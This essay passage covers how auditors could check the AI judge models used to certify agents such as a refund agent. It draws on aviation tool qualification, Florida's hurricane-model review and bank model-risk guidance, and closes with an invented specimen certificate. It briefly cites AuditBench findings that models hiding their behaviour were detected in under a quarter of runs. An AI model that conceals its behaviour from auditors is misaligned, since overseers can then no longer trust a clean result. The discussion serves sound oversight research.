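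A tester also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Aircraft makers have a rule for this, because they use software to write and check the software that flies the aircraft. The industry standard DO-178C covers the software on the aircraft, and another, DO-330, covers the tools. Tool qualification is a procedure for showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular job. According to the FAS, a forum on aviation software, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

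The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standards in its title as one acceptable way to comply with the US aviation regulator's rules. The standards set five levels of tool qualification, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| What the tool does | If failure of the aircraft's software could be catastrophic | If failure would be minor |
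|---|---|---|
| Produces software that goes on the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and its result also replaces another check or a step in development | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Checks something, and all the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same checking tool can therefore need different amounts of evidence in two projects. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the standards rely on several filters to catch errors, and that replacing another check with a tool's result removes a filter. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe all of its functions, and somebody must verify that the tool meets them.

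Suppose a judge model misses 40 per cent of the refund agent's failures, and an auditor who reads the same transcripts misses 50 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 20 per cent. Without the auditor, the judge would have to miss only 20 per cent to give the same protection. Catching all of six planted defects would support a miss rate below 40 per cent, but supporting a rate below 20 per cent would require catching all of 14.

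An AI certification scheme could adopt the rule without much of the paperwork. An auditor who reads every transcript would need little evidence about the tool. An auditor who relies on the tool's score for improper refunds, but still reviews the agent's code and shoppers' complaints, would need measured error rates. If a passing score also replaced the code review, the scheme should require much stronger evidence, and stronger still for an agent that advises patients on doses.

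DO-330 divides the work between user and developer, which suits commercial tools. The user specifies what the tool must do, installs it and tests it in their own setting, while the developer documents and tests the tool itself. If the vendor won't supply enough evidence, the user can supply the rest, or qualify the tool at a lower level and keep the other checks. An auditor whose vendor won't cooperate could similarly use the tool to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to decide the verdict.

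The standards also limit how many layers of tools need qualification. According to another paper from the FAS, tools used to build or check a tool at the four highest qualification levels must be qualified too if nobody verifies their output. Tools used to build or check a tool at the lowest level, TQL-5, don't need qualification.

Aircraft makers sometimes run two different tools in the hope that they won't have to qualify either, or can qualify them less strictly. The forum could not agree on how far to allow this. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) gives a personal view that two tools count as different only if someone has taken steps to prevent them from making the same error. They can't share code libraries, and even writing both in the same programming language may be a problem. By that standard, two AI testing products that use the same judge model count as one tool.

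Qualification is weaker evidence for a judge model than for a program that checks code against a coding standard. The program can have complete written requirements, but nobody can list in advance every reply that counts as an improper refund. A judge could therefore meet all its written requirements and still mislabel the next transcript. Qualification would show that the vendor had controlled its work, but auditors would still need the judge's error rates. A startup that has changed its prompts every week without keeping records would also struggle with the process.

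### Florida's experts inspect secret models

Vendors often refuse to publish their methods because competitors would copy them. Florida faced this problem with the computer models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses when setting prices. A Florida Senate document acknowledged that publishing everything about a model would let others replicate it, and that the model would then lose all its value to its vendor.

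In 1995 Florida created a commission to review the models. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), the commission's 12 members include actuaries, a statistician, a meteorologist, a computer scientist, a structural engineer and the state's advocate for insurance consumers. Vendors would not explain their secrets in the commission's public meetings, but were willing to if the information stayed confidential and under their control. The legislature therefore exempted these secrets from the state's public records and open meetings laws.

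The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) sends a team of experts to the vendor's office, where they can inspect its data and code. The team also supervises live runs of the model, so that the vendor can't adjust it to produce the desired results. At a closed meeting, the vendor shows the commission its trade secrets, hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves. The state records the whole meeting. The commission then votes in public, and a model must meet every standard to be accepted.

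Six hurricane models passed outside review under the 2023 standards. Several of the companies behind them have submitted models for more than 20 years, which is good evidence against the claim that such review would destroy a vendor's business. These vendors have a stronger incentive to submit than most AI testing companies, because Florida's insurers need accepted models for their rate filings. An AI testing company might refuse the same inspection until certification schemes or large buyers required it.

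The commission also has a useful rule for errors. If a vendor discovers that its customers have a different model from the one the commission accepted, it must report the difference without delay and explain the cause. If correcting it changes the expected loss in any ZIP Code by more than 1 per cent, for example from $500 to $506 a year, the commission suspends its acceptance at once and the vendor has 60 days to fix the model. Moody's, which kept quiet about the coding error in its ratings model, now owns one of the six hurricane models and would have to report such an error there.

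A model could meet all the commission's standards, including the required comparisons and statistical tests, and still be wrong about future losses. The commission defines "accurate" as meeting those standards, and acknowledges that a model can't be expected to match known facts exactly. It has little choice, because Florida would have to wait a very long time for enough hurricanes to test the forecasts properly. Experts who inspected a judge model, by contrast, could also measure how often it was wrong.

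The process is also slow. Vendors had to give notice by 1 November 2026 for reviews in early 2027 and votes between May and July. Acceptance will last until November 2029. The state covers the commission's costs, including members' expenses, but each vendor has to prepare a long submission and make its staff available.

### Examining the vendor's materials

A cheaper approach is to have an accountant examine the vendor's product. Thomson Reuters publishes checklists, work programmes and sample reports that accountants use in SOC 2 examinations. Its *Independent Accountant's Report* contains an outside accountant's March 2026 opinion on the latest edition of these materials.

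The accountant examined whether the materials agree with professional standards, cover everything relevant in those standards except for stated omissions, and identify the publisher's own opinions. These criteria concern the materials' content, not whether auditors who use the checklists find more faults. The report also lists the user's responsibilities, which include deciding whether the materials suit the client, adapting them and training staff.

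This is still a worthwhile service, because without it 100 small firms might each have to compare the same checklist with the standards. But even if a good checklist includes a step for checking that the list of people who left the company is complete, an auditor can tick the box without doing the check. For an AI testing tool, a similar examination could confirm that the vendor has prompts for every requirement in AIUC-1, but it would not reveal that the judge misses 40 per cent of improper refunds.

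The payment-card industry verifies scanning tools by testing their results. Many businesses that accept cards online must have an approved scanning vendor use its software every three months to look for security weaknesses in their systems reachable from the internet. To be approved, a vendor scans a test network where the industry's standards council has planted weaknesses, and the council compares the vendor's report with the list of what it planted. Vendors must requalify every year.

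An AI certification scheme could copy this procedure by making each vendor test a new set of faulty refund agents every year. The scheme should also publish the results, because a shop that looks up which scanning vendors are approved can't see whether one finds more weaknesses than another. Since vendors know the test is coming, they may prepare for it more carefully than for a customer's scan, so the scheme could submit some of its faulty agents under the name of an ordinary customer.

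### Leaving the tests to the user

Regulators may instead expect the company that uses a vendor's model to validate it. American bank regulators have expected this for years, and in April 2026 they replaced the guidance in place since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC, one of those regulators, describes the new approach as risk-based in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

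Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should understand how a vendor's model works, what data the vendor used to develop it and how well it performs. The bank, or an outside party it chooses, should validate the model and then keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The same principles apply even though a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. Regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence in the bank to get changes made.

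The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that buys a judge model to test its own customer-service agent therefore has to work out suitable controls for itself.

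Insurance rules vary more. Under Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, an insurer that calculates its capital with its own approved model must meet the usual requirements even for parts that come from a vendor. Florida, by contrast, forbids insurers to modify an accepted hurricane model in their rate filings. This stops insurers from adjusting a model to justify a higher price, but it also means they can't simply correct for a fault they find.

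Users can find weaknesses in a tool that a central tester would miss. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of failures on average, but only 55 per cent in Spanish. If a third of a retailer's customers write in Spanish, the retailer's auditor has a reason to measure the Spanish figure, which the vendor may never have thought to check.

To measure a tool's sensitivity on 200 real failures from an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, an auditor has to label about 4,000 replies. At five minutes each, that takes about 333 hours. None of the six large firms that the FRC reviewed formally measured how its tools affected audit quality, so even large firms may not do this work unless someone requires it.

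### Who would pay, and how the tests could keep up

Small auditors can't spend 333 hours validating every tool they use. If 30 firms that use the same tool split one validation, each would contribute about 11 hours. Each firm would then only need to check whether the results apply to its own clients, perhaps by labelling 100 replies from the agent under audit. Vendors could also pay for the shared work, as long as somebody else chose the tester and published the results.

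Brundage and colleagues propose institutions that could organise the verification of audit tools. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. This body would be a natural owner for a secret collection of faulty agents. Two of the proposal's listed contributors work for AIUC, whose tests such a body would presumably examine.

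The proposal also ranks audits by four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception by the company. It describes the highest level as not yet feasible. The AuditBench results suggest one reason for caution about the higher levels. When the hardest models concealed their behaviour, the investigator found it in fewer than a quarter of runs, so a clean result was weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

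Vendors may train their tools on any test they have seen. AuditBench is public, so a vendor could tune its tool to find only the benchmark's 14 behaviours. A tester can detect this by mixing published defects with new ones. If a tool finds 95 per cent of the published defects but 60 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the 60 per cent figure is more reliable. The tester has to keep making new defects, which is a good reason to give the job to a permanent body. Organisers of proficiency tests could use the same defects.

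Frequent updates are a more serious problem. A vendor might change its judge's instructions every month, and repeating an inspection like Florida's that often would be impractical. But once people have labelled a set of replies, a tester can run each new version of the judge on them overnight. If the error rates hardly change, the earlier validation can stand until the next full review. If they change by more than an agreed amount, auditors should stop relying on the tool until somebody investigates. Aviation has a comparable rule. When a qualified tool changes, its user analyses the effects and repeats whatever tests the analysis calls for. The tester should keep the labelled replies away from the vendor, or the vendor may gradually fit the judge to them.

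Open-source tools are easier for auditors to inspect and modify, but they need validation too. Florida has a public hurricane model alongside the commercial ones, and Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* shows that the state required it to pass the same review. AI certification schemes should also hold open tools to the same review as commercial ones, since people were already using the free scanners when researchers found errors in them. An auditor could also combine a public judge, whose errors anyone can measure, with private prompts that developers haven't seen.

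### What a certificate could disclose

A certificate can't include all this evidence, but it could have a page for buyers on what the auditor knew about the tool. The specimen below is for the refund agent, and its names and figures are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| System tested | RefundAgent 4.2; English-language chat; refunds up to $50; tested 9–11 November 2026 |
| Tool and version | TrialRun 7.3; judge instructions of 1 October 2026 |
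| Owner | TrialRun Ltd, which does no other business with the agent's developer. The judge model and the agent's model come from different companies |
| Who did what | TrialRun wrote the prompts and scoring rules; the auditor ran the test and set the 3% limit |
| Result | The judge flagged 72 of 4,000 conversations (1.8%) |
| Judge's error rates | In an outside laboratory's test of this version, the judge caught 160 of 200 failures (80%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 2,000 acceptable replies (0.5%) |
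| Estimated true failure rate | 1.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 2.3% |
| Planted defects | The tool found 59 of 59 agents that believed a false claim of identity, and 12 of 20 that gave in to polite persistence |
| Auditor's own reading | The auditor judged 20 of the 72 flagged replies acceptable, and found one missed failure in 300 unflagged replies |
| Overrides | None in this audit. In the past year the auditor overrode the tool's verdict in 3 of 60 audits: twice from pass to fail, once from fail to pass |
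| Not tested | Wrongful refusals; refunds above $50; other languages |
| Lapses | On 11 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions |

The estimated failure rate comes from the same correction as before: (0.018 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.795, or 1.6 per cent. The interval accounts for chance variation in both the laboratory's measurements and the test of the agent. A retailer that expects patient, polite fraudsters should pay more attention to the 12 out of 20 result, and might ask for more tests of that kind before buying.

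If the vendor has no error rates or won't release them, the auditor should write "not measured" or "withheld" in that row and leave out the estimated failure rate. The buyer would then know that 1.8 per cent is only the share of replies the judge flagged. A vendor that sees "withheld" on its customers' certificates would also have a commercial reason to get its tool tested.

The override row becomes more useful as the record grows. Three overrides in 60 audits are too few to show whether the auditor favours clients, but 20 consecutive overrides that each changed a fail to a pass would give the scheme's owner a reason to read the transcripts.
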